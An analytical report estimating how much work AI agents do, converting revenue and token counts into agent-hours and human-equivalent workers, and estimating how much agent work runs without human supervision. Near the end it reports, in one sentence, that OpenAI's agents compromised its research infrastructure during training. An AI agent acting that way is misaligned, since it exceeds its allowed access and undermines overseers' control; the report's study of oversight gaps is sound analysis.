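Anthropic's IPO filing raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In it, the company states that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the new model does the work with 40% fewer tokens at the same price per token, revenue and tokens fall together, and dividing revenue by the old blended price still gives the right token count. If it uses as many tokens as before but each costs 40% less, the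 same calculation gives an estimate 40% too low.

Revenue can also grow faster than tokens when customers move to more expensive models. This effect could be large, because OpenRouter's token and spending figures imply that closed models cost about eight times as much per token as other models. A customer who switched from an open-weight model to a closed one could spend far more while using fewer tokens.

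Anthropic's revenue per token may have risen for a time. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 144% while its computing costs grew 64%, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Higher revenue per token could explain the difference, but so could more efficient software or a shift of chips from training to serving customers. Revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

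The pattern then reversed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter. Revenue grew 47% and computing costs grew 77%, so revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72. But tokens did not necessarily grow faster than revenue, because Anthropic's computing costs rose faster than its capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts.

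### What cloud companies' earnings add

The cloud revenue that Amazon, Google and Microsoft report every quarter is a much weaker guide to token volume than an AI developer's own sales, because it includes storage, databases, ordinary computing and chips rented for training. Chip rental revenue also can't be divided by a price per token, since customers pay for capacity.

Payments for capacity also don't follow use closely. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and it recorded cloud expenses as the capacity became available. A jump in a cloud company's revenue may therefore mean that it delivered a new data center to a customer, who might use it for training or take months to fill it. Commitments to future spending are even less informative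 about present use. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, many times its total computing expense so far.

Cloud revenue can also count money from the same tokens twice. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to Anthropic, which may spend some of it renting Amazon's chips. Amazon earns income from both the commission and the rent. Adding Amazon's AI income to Anthropic's gross revenue and dividing the sum by a blended price therefore counts some tokens more than once.

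Cloud revenue can also be a misleading measure of growth when AI developers change how they obtain chips. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing power as a service from suppliers such as Amazon and Google. It now increasingly leases the equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with Broadcom, and it also has contracts with SpaceX. As more of its models run on this capacity, its token use could keep rising while its payments to the large cloud companies level off.

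## From tokens to hours of agent work

Logs of real use allow a fairly direct estimate of how many tokens an agent uses in an hour. The number of tokens per human-equivalent hour is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the agents achieve.

### Tokens per agent-hour

An agent's hourly rate depends on how fast the model writes, how much of the hour it spends writing, and how much it reads for each token it writes:

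> tokens per agent-hour = output tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time spent writing × (1 + input tokens per output token)

An agent that writes 35 tokens per second without pausing writes 126,000 tokens an hour. If it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, as Epoch AI assumed for coding agents in its estimate of chip capacity, it processes about 3 million tokens an hour in total. The total is about 13 million if it reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, and about 38 million if it reads 300.

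In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, agents were active for 2,783 hours, measured from each request to the final answer. They spent 41% of that time generating text and almost all the rest waiting for tools to finish, such as a program running its tests. They wrote 187 million tokens, or 67,000 per active hour, at about 45 per second while writing. With 294 input tokens for each output token, input and output together come to about 20 million tokens per active hour.

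Counting steps gives the same result. An average step took about 28 seconds, so an agent completed about 128 steps an hour. It took in about 154,000 tokens at each step.

The result also depends on whether waiting time counts. Sessions stayed open for 8.2 hours on average, and the agent spent 92% of that time waiting for its user. Dividing the same tokens by the full length of the sessions gives 1.6 million tokens per hour. Agent-hours should include only the time an agent is working, so 20 million is the right figure. Using 1.6 million instead would make the estimated number of hours more than 12 times as high.

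### Other recorded runs

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes METR's figures for an experiment with models that are now about two years old. In each eight-hour run, the agents read about 29 million input tokens and wrote 499,000, or 58 read for each one written. They wrote 62,000 tokens an hour, almost as many as the agents in Zhu and colleagues' newer logs. The total rate in those logs is more than five times as high, almost entirely because the agents read more. The tasks and tools were different, so this is only a rough guide to how the rate has changed.

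*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. It defines "vibe coding" as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. Three benchmarks cover other kinds of work. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents try to reproduce software vulnerabilities. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), they have up to eight hours to make scientific programs run faster. *TerraBench* (2026) tests them on questions about climate and environmental data.

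| Recorded work | Tokens | Agent time | Tokens per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 developers' coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.1 billion | 2,783 hours | 20 million |
| Vibe coding (Baumann and colleagues) | 2.7 million per 100 lines kept | 10.7 minutes | about 15 million |
| Reproducing vulnerabilities with the model GLM-5.2 (*ReproBench*) | 4.9 million per run | 25 minutes | 12 million |
| Speeding up programs, nine models (Liu and colleagues) | 21–93 million per run | up to 8 hours | at least 2.6–12 million |
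| METR's older runs (caseymilkweed) | 29.5 million per run | 8 hours | 3.7 million |
| Earth data (*TerraBench*) | 820 million | 1,507 hours | 0.5 million |

The vibe-coding rate is approximate because it divides one median by another. The figures from Liu and colleagues are minimums because an agent that finished early would have used its tokens in less than eight hours. The nine models in their study used similar numbers of tokens per step, between 82,000 and 98,000, but averaged from 254 to 967 steps per task, so the differences in total tokens came mostly from the number of steps.

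TerraBench's rate is low partly because its runs were short. They averaged about 100,000 tokens over 11 minutes, so the context had little time to grow. The open-source models also ran on four workstation graphics cards, which probably slowed them down.

The design of an agent system can also greatly change the ratio of input to output tokens. *NatureBench* (2026), in which coding agents try to match the results of published scientific papers, reports 8.25 million input tokens and 31,900 output tokens per task for GPT-5.5, a ratio of 259 to 1. In *Tokenomics* (2026), a team of agents wrote software by exchanging messages, and input made up 54% of the tokens. At that ratio, an agent generating 35 output tokens per second without pause would use fewer than 300,000 tokens per hour, counting both input and output.

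Agents also vary in the share of time they spend generating tokens. OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them came from the 10,000 agents that found the proof, each agent generated about 148,000 tokens an hour, more than twice the coding agents' rate. Agents working on a proof probably spend much less time waiting for tools than coding agents do.

### An average for all agents

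The agents that use most of the world's agentic tokens probably have shorter contexts than the ones Zhu and colleagues logged. On OpenRouter, agent and coding requests averaged 48,000 to 61,000 tokens. At the coding agents' pace of 128 requests an hour, that would be 6 to 8 million tokens per agent-hour.

Suppose that half of all agentic tokens go to agents that use 20 million an hour and half to agents that use 7 million. Every trillion tokens then supports 25,000 hours of work by the first group and 71,000 by the second. That is 96,000 agent-hours in total, or an average of about 10 million tokens per hour. Using the midpoint of the two rates, 13.5 million, would undercount the hours by nearly a quarter.

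Slow agents have a large effect on this average even when they use few of the tokens. If just 5% of agentic tokens went to agents that used 0.5 million an hour, those agents would make up about half of all agent-hours, and the average would fall to around 5 million tokens an hour. They are easy to miss in data on tokens or spending because they account for so little of either.

Ten million tokens per agent-hour, including cached input, is a reasonable working value for late 2026, though it could be off by a factor of about 3 in either direction. The resulting range of 3.3 to 30 million includes every rate in the table except TerraBench's and the lowest minimum from Liu and colleagues.

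### Why the rate drifts

A figure for tokens per agent-hour measured in one year can be badly wrong for the next, because models with room for longer contexts use more tokens at every step. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, Claude averaged 203,000 input tokens per step and Codex 122,000, mainly because Claude's models could hold several times as much text. If all Codex users switched to Claude and the number of steps per hour stayed the same, their tokens per agent-hour would rise by two-thirds.

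Doubling a model's writing speed would raise the rate by only about a quarter, because agents spend most of their time waiting for tools. Faster tools could raise it more. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tool calls.

Token counts also depend on how each company divides text into tokens. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, average input ranged from 23 million to 259 million tokens per attempt, depending on the model and platform. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5 on every platform. Some of that gap may come from how the two companies count tokens, so replacing one model with another could change the total even if the agents did the same things.

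*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) points out that the amount of cached input varies with the server's caching policy, so a token rate that excludes cached input varies too. The rate in Zhu and colleagues' logs is 20 million tokens per agent-hour with cached input and 0.9 million without it. About 19% of the uncached input was new text, and the rest was old text that had dropped out of the cache. If servers never discarded anything from the cache, the uncached rate would fall to about 0.23 million with no change in the agents' work. The full count would stay the same, so it is a steadier basis for estimating hours.

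Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, can lower the number of tokens per agent-hour. In the earlier invented run of 100 steps, the first prompt has 20,000 tokens and each later step adds 1,000, so a single agent reads 6.95 million tokens. Four subagents that take 25 steps each read 800,000 apiece, or 3.2 million in all, because none builds up a long context. If every step takes equally long, the agent-hours stay the same and the tokens per agent-hour fall by more than half. The main agent's instructions and the subagents' reports would offset a little of this reduction.

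Dividing all the subagents' tokens by the length of the session overstates the number of tokens per agent-hour. Four subagents running at once for an hour log four agent-hours, so counting only one would make the rate four times too high. Baumann and colleagues found that agents used subagents in 48% of Claude Code sessions, so the problem is common.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

For human-equivalent hours, the best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. In October 2025 it asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support on tasks that AI could already do:

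> digital workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per worker-day

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also made a second estimate of 20 trillion, assuming that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and that customers' software added 25% more tokens. It combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

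Epoch AI used two approaches to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first is based on thinking speed. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by that number gives 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

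Thinking speed is weak evidence for converting tokens to hours of work because the conversion depends on a GPT-5 token being worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI itself gives translation as a case where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person. METR's tasks at least allow a comparison of people and AI on the same work.

The calculation may also mix input and output tokens. To estimate what an hour's work costs, Epoch AI prices GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks at $10 per million, which is a price for output tokens. But the 19 trillion figure comes partly from a calculation that counts every token a chip processes without separating input from output. If much of the 19 trillion was input, dividing it by the number of output tokens a task needs would overestimate the number of workers.

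The rewriting of Bun shows how large this error could be. Claude used about 79 billion tokens to do an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 human-equivalent hours of work, or 8 to 13 million tokens for each of those hours. Counting only output tokens gives 69,000 to 115,000 per hour, around the bottom of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The divisor for converting tokens to hours therefore needs to be more than 100 times as large when the total includes cached input as when it covers only output.

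At 20 million tokens per agent-hour, the Bun figures imply that each agent-hour produced about 1.5 to 2.5 human-equivalent hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a somewhat higher speed, with agents typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. Agents often write code in one attempt and need to look up less. METR adds that its human times are probably too long because the people it hired didn't know the projects, so the agents' advantage over an experienced employee might be smaller.

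### Other ways to count workers

An older method compares computing power with the human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. OpenAI's chips performed around 10²⁵ operations a day, so the method gives

> 10²⁵ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the actual ratio is only about 70. The method counts brains that work around the clock, so the same computing power would equal 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Token use on real tasks is better evidence, because nobody knows with any precision how many operations per second the brain performs, and a model may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain for the same task.

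Caseymilkweed started from costs. In METR's data, about $80 of model use did work that took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. That was about half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment. Caseymilkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers, but chips can run all day, so they could do 24 million eight-hour days of work each day. Prices for model use also include the provider's profit, so $6 of use may take less than half an hour of chip time.

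*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million "digital employees" in early 2026. It assumes that the equivalent of 3.6 million H200 chips run models for users, that each group of eight chips can generate 3,000 tokens per second, and that half of this capacity is left idle to cover busy periods. At 100 tokens per second for each digital employee, a group supports 15. The estimate is of agents running at once, whose work could differ greatly from that of the same number of people. The article suggests that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much code and text as a person but are no faster at operating ordinary desktop software.

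The article also treats input as almost free, which is a serious error when estimating the number of digital employees from revenue. It calculates that $90 billion a year would pay for 8.7 million of them at $15 per million output tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, output accounted for only 11% of the cost at list prices, and most of the rest came from re-reading cached text. If output is 11% of the cost, the same revenue would pay for about 1 million digital employees.

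The estimates of 7 million, 8 million and 6.8 million don't confirm one another, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers one company in 2025, caseymilkweed's covers the world's chips at the end of 2024, and the 6.8 million figure counts agents instead of human-equivalent workers.

### How much tokens per task vary

All estimates of human-equivalent work depend on how many tokens a task takes, which Bai and colleagues measured most thoroughly. They ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 problems, for a total of 16,000 runs, using the same agent software and no human help. When a model repeated a problem, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, far below the 30-fold difference at the extreme. Average token use per run was about 7 million tokens higher on the problem that used the most than on the one that used the fewest.

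Most of this variation would even out in a worldwide average over millions of runs, but differences between models would not. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models' relative token use was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so the gap did not arise because some models were attempting harder work. If many users switched from one company's models to another's, the average number of tokens per human-equivalent hour could change noticeably even if people gave agents the same tasks.

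Models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on problems they failed to solve. On the 100 problems that no model solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens than on the problems that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. In expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. When the four runs on each problem were ranked by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped improving.

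Logs of finished work are a much better source for these rates than the agents' own forecasts. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code, run commands if it wished, and predict its token use before starting. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All the models tended to predict too few tokens, especially for input. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

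The number of tokens per human-equivalent hour may also rise with the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that agents' cost per hour of human work is going up. A software engineer charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but the input tokens an agent uses grow faster than its number of steps. With the same invented prompt sizes as before, an agent that takes 400 steps uses almost 40 times as many input tokens as one that takes 50. Caching, summaries and subagents hold the cost down, so the cost per hour need not rise. Still, a rate measured on one-hour tasks could be much too low for tasks that take a person several days.

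### What worker-equivalents leave out

The main objection to these estimates is that a "worker" suggests someone who can do a whole job. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs also require working with other people, knowing what happened before, and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

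Agents also waste much of their output. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of agent-written code ended up in what developers saved to their projects, mostly because the developers chose to leave the rest out. Discarded code is an imperfect measure of waste, since developers often ask agents to explain existing code, which produces nothing to save. But more tokens don't reliably mean more work in controlled tests either. In the first version of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GLM-5.3 used nearly twice as many tokens as Hy4-Preview but cut running time by 28% on average, compared with 36% for Hy4-Preview.

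Epoch AI replies to the first point that its estimate covers only tasks AI can already do, and says that 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees. On this reading, the estimate is a limit on how much work the hardware could do if people gave it only suitable tasks. This is a fair defense, and the limit should become more informative as agents learn to do more kinds of work.

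But users can't always tell which tasks are suitable for an agent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failed attempts use tokens too, often more than successful ones. An estimate that converts tokens to work using only successful runs will therefore overstate how much work people get done.

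Waste doesn't cause the same problem for agent-hours. An agent that spends an hour reopening the same files may do nothing useful, but it is able to run commands and change files the whole time, so the full hour counts.

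## How much of the work runs without a person watching

An agent uses the same chips and costs its user the same amount whether or not anyone is watching it. The unsupervised share of agent-hours, the last term of the core formula, therefore can't be derived from figures for computing power, tokens or revenue. The evidence has to come from studies of how people use agents. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the usage records and have published the largest studies, which mainly cover their own products.

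### Grades of supervision

People oversee agents in four main ways, and only approving actions or watching them happen makes an hour supervised:

| What the person does | Example | Supervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Allows or refuses every command | Yes |
| Watches and interrupts | Reads the agent's messages as they appear and stops it if it goes wrong | Yes |
| Reviews results afterwards | Reads the finished code before adding it to a product | No |
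| Nothing | Leaves a scheduled job running and never reads its output | No |

Reviewing results afterwards can prevent a lot of harm, because a programmer can still reject bad code. But it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file or sending an email, so hours that are only reviewed afterwards count as unsupervised. Counting later review as supervision would make the unsupervised share much lower.

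The line between supervised and unsupervised work is blurred because a person may approve an agent's first few commands, watch for a while and then leave, all within one session. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the most automated arrangement as "management by exception", in which software takes tasks from a queue and hands them to agents, and a person steps in only when something fails.

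Logs record approvals and interruptions but not attention, so every estimate of the unsupervised share has to guess at it.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code and its API

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled in about six weeks and newcomers give the agent less freedom.

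New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but experienced users may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but experienced users may or may not have been watching during the other 91% of turns.

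Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. According to a Chinese account of the results, 虎嗅网's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. People therefore gave much of their direction between turns, when the agent was not running.

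The February study also covered customers' own software, which uses Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Zhu and colleagues' coding agents took 128 steps an hour. At that pace, with one tool call per step, a rate of 0.8% would mean about one irreversible action an hour. The true rate for coding agents is probably lower, since programmers can usually undo changes to code.

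The unsupervised share of these calls was probably higher than the 27% implied by the 73% figure, for two reasons. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent's job is to moderate it. "In the loop in some way" is also a looser standard than approving or monitoring the agent's actions.

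Other limits of the study could bias the figure in the opposite direction. Anthropic can't link API requests into sessions or see what a customer's software does with a tool call. The software might ask an employee to approve the call before running it. Some calls also came from tests that simulated the actions.

Humans were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

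### Why the median turn says little about hours

Suppose an agent completes 100 turns, of which 95 last 45 seconds and 5 last an hour. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the five long turns take up 300 of the 371 minutes, or 81% of the time. The total unwatched time therefore depends mostly on whether anyone watched those five turns.

Real turn lengths are less extreme but follow the same pattern. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies that use Claude Code, the median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. In a thousand such sessions, the shorter half would total at most 500 minutes and the longest ten at least 337.

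Long turns also had less human involvement. Jellyfish Research classified supervision as low when a person was active at most 30% of the time. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and 83% of those above the 99.9th. If the short and long turns in the invented example had these rates, supervision would be low in 13% of turns but 69% of hours. The share of turns with low supervision can therefore be several times smaller than the share of hours.

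A serious weakness of the measure is that it depends on visible activity such as typing, so a person who watched silently for an hour would appear absent. Some long runs also contained little work. One agent ran for over three hours while it waited for an automated build and test process to finish, and another just checked something every ten minutes.

Subagents have the opposite effect, because a long turn in which several of them work at once contains more agent-hours than its length suggests.

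This problem affects Anthropic's sample of tool calls less, because an agent that makes 500 calls has 500 chances to appear in it. But in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a few slow calls took up most of the time that agents spent on tools. If people tend to leave during slow calls, a larger share of hours than of calls is unsupervised.

### Several agents and one person

More than 5 million people a week were using Codex by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records to measure how many agents each person ran at once, counting agents as simultaneous if turns in separate conversations overlapped for at least 30 seconds. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 67% of users on business plans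 and 64% on personal plans never ran two at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's employees.

If a person can closely follow only one agent at a time, parallel work sets a minimum for the unsupervised share:

> unsupervised share ≥ 1 − (hours people spend watching ÷ agent-hours)

If ten people work for an hour, and seven run one agent each, two run two each and one runs four, the agents run for 15 hours in total. Even if each person watches one agent the whole time, they can watch only 10 of those hours, so at least a third are unsupervised. This mix of users is close to the one Johnston and colleagues found. However, the example assumes that people run their highest number of agents for the whole hour, which could make the minimum too high because the overlap may have lasted less than a minute. It also assumes perfect attention, which makes the minimum too low. The minimum is much higher where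 agents are much more common. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026.

Even one agent is hard to follow in full. The agents that Zhu and colleagues logged wrote about 1,100 tokens per active minute, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. Some of that output is reasoning that users can't see, and people following an agent usually skim what it writes. With three agents, a person has to skim three times as much and remember what each one is doing. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from trying to supervise several agents.

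People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of users on personal plans who sent at least one request for a task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For tasks of more than one hour, the share rose from 35% to 70%.

These are shares of users, so they don't show that long requests became 12 times as common. A person who sends more requests of every kind is more likely to send at least one long one. The data also come from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their conversations, and they exclude businesses. Still, a rise this large probably reflects a real change in what people delegate, and users have good reason to do something else while an agent does a day's worth of work.

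### Automatic approval and scheduled agents

Anthropic's figures on automatic approval are already out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a new default for the Pro, Max and Team plans. The new default allows longer autonomous work and tries to catch dangerous commands. Unless many users have switched back, automatic approval must now be far more common than the 20–40% of sessions in the February study. The change reduces supervision less than it reduces manual approvals, because some users will keep watching.

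Scheduled agents often start with no one present. Axios reports that one click in Codex sets up a daily job that reads the user's calendar and unread messages and prepares a morning summary. Osmani lists features for scheduled, repeating and background work in both Claude Code and Codex. The main studies miss most of this activity because Anthropic's turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues left batch jobs out of their figures for how long agents run.

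Anthropic's API sample contains some work of this kind. Claude scored groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and monitoring email for urgent messages 7.5. All three scored below 2 for risk. A personal agent that handles someone's email and calendar could therefore add many unsupervised hours at little added risk, although a mistake with an important email could still cause serious problems.

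### What models can do and how far people trust them

Models can work alone for much longer than most people let them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. At the Bun rewrite's rate of 1.5 to 2.5 human-equivalent hours per agent-hour, one agent would need 11 to 18 hours for a 27-hour task. But in the Jellyfish data, which run to late April 2026, only one session in a thousand lasted longer than 94 minutes.

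Errors in the time horizons are unlikely to explain the difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies to the 27-hour figure, the lower end is about 12 hours, which would still mean at least five hours of agent work.

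Anthropic argued in February that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its main evidence was that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust was growing independently of the models' abilities. Jellyfish Research found that the length of the longest turns was more closely tied to new models. The longest turns it measured rose above 150 minutes after the release of Opus 4.7, then settled near 90.

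People may have good reasons to keep checking agents' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long agents can work reliably. One extrapolation for September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for that work. The comparison is imperfect because the 26.7 hours come from a general index of model ability, not from METR's tests, and because some tasks that people delegate at work may be impossible for anyone.

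Another result from OpenAI suggests a smaller gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That is close to METR's 50% success standard, but on tasks about a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. A user who checks on an agent every few minutes may therefore be judging its reliability correctly. Either way, time horizons are a poor guide to the unsupervised share, because they measure what an agent can finish, not whether anyone is watching.

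### A range for the unsupervised share

None of these studies directly measures the unsupervised share of agent-hours, so the best available approach is to divide the hours into kinds and make a guess for each. The table gives low, middle and high guesses for late 2026, excluding AI developers' own use.

| Kind of work | Share of agent-hours (low, middle, high) | Part of it unsupervised (low, middle, high) |
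|---|---|---|
| Short interactive turns | 50%, 40%, 20% | 15%, 20%, 40% |
| Long interactive turns | 30%, 30%, 30% | 50%, 70%, 90% |
| Scheduled and other work with no user present | 20%, 30%, 50% | 90%, 95%, 100% |

Multiplying the share of each kind of work by the fraction of it that runs unsupervised, then adding the results, gives about 41% in the low case, 58% in the middle case and 85% in the high case. A working value of 60% with an error factor of 1.5 gives a range of 40% to 90%, which covers all three.

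Jellyfish Research's 83% figure for the longest turns suggests that most long turns go unwatched, though the true share must be lower if many users watch without typing. Anthropic found no human in at least 27% of API calls, which makes the guess of 30% plausible for work with no user present. But that sample is from early 2026, and the spread of scheduled agents could have pushed the share well above 30% since then. There is almost no evidence on how often people look away during short turns.

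The share could fall outside 40–90%, and could be as low as 25% if most people with automatic approval still watch their agents and scheduled jobs use few hours. The data also come almost entirely from American companies' products and mostly from programming. China may process half of the world's tokens, and the studies by Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover agents that run on Chinese models. The 40–90% range is therefore a judgment, with much less support than the ranges for chips or prices.

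## Agent work that the public record misses

Revenue and published token counts mainly cover agents that customers pay for. They miss most of the agents that AI laboratories run for their own research, open-weight models on private or rented machines, and models that large companies run for their own staff, so estimates based on them are too low. Estimates from chip sales include most of the hardware behind this work, but can't separate agent work from training, recommender systems and other uses of the chips.

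### Agents inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, is the closest thing to a published count of the hours that agents work inside a laboratory. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each human workday came with 24.8 agent-hours, or about one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

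This figure is already in hours, so using it requires no guesses about caching, prices or tokens per agent-hour. Wilmers and colleagues reported a similar ratio for Anthropic, six to one, though it covers only interactive agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by another Anthropic measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That measure weights tasks by how long people work on them, so it can't be converted into agent-hours.

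In an appendix to its post, OpenAI defines "researcher" as anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and says the figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a person runs at once, but doesn't say whether the 3.1 ratio includes their hours. If it excludes them, the true ratio could be much higher. The post also doesn't give the number of researchers, so readers can't calculate the total, but the ratio implies 24,800 agent-hours per working day for every 1,000 researchers.

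Large research runs may fall outside the count. The Navier–Stokes run took up to 880,000 agent-hours, as many as 1,000 researchers would use in 35 working days at the August rate. Training can also involve agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and if a task requires running code, each attempt is a short agent run. OpenAI's post includes data on the computing power for this training but not on the agent-hours. These hours also matter for oversight. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training in July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

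By October, running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, which describes this as an elevenfold increase. That implies a starting point of about 0.5, which must date from before June. The October average is equivalent to about 46 agent-hours a day. For comparison, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June the heaviest 1% of the company's daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

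Running time grew about 1.8-fold between mid-August and October, while the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose about fourfold, from just over $600 to $2,400. This agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) says OpenAI warns that value can rise because of more expensive models or changes in how models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity. This compares a median with an average, but the gap is large enough to make spending a doubtful guide to growth in hours.

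Growth in a typical user's tokens can be even more misleading. OpenAI found that the median research employee's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives a 124-fold rise in output since December. Total use probably grew more slowly, because the median researcher used agents very little at the start of the year, while heavy users were already running many.

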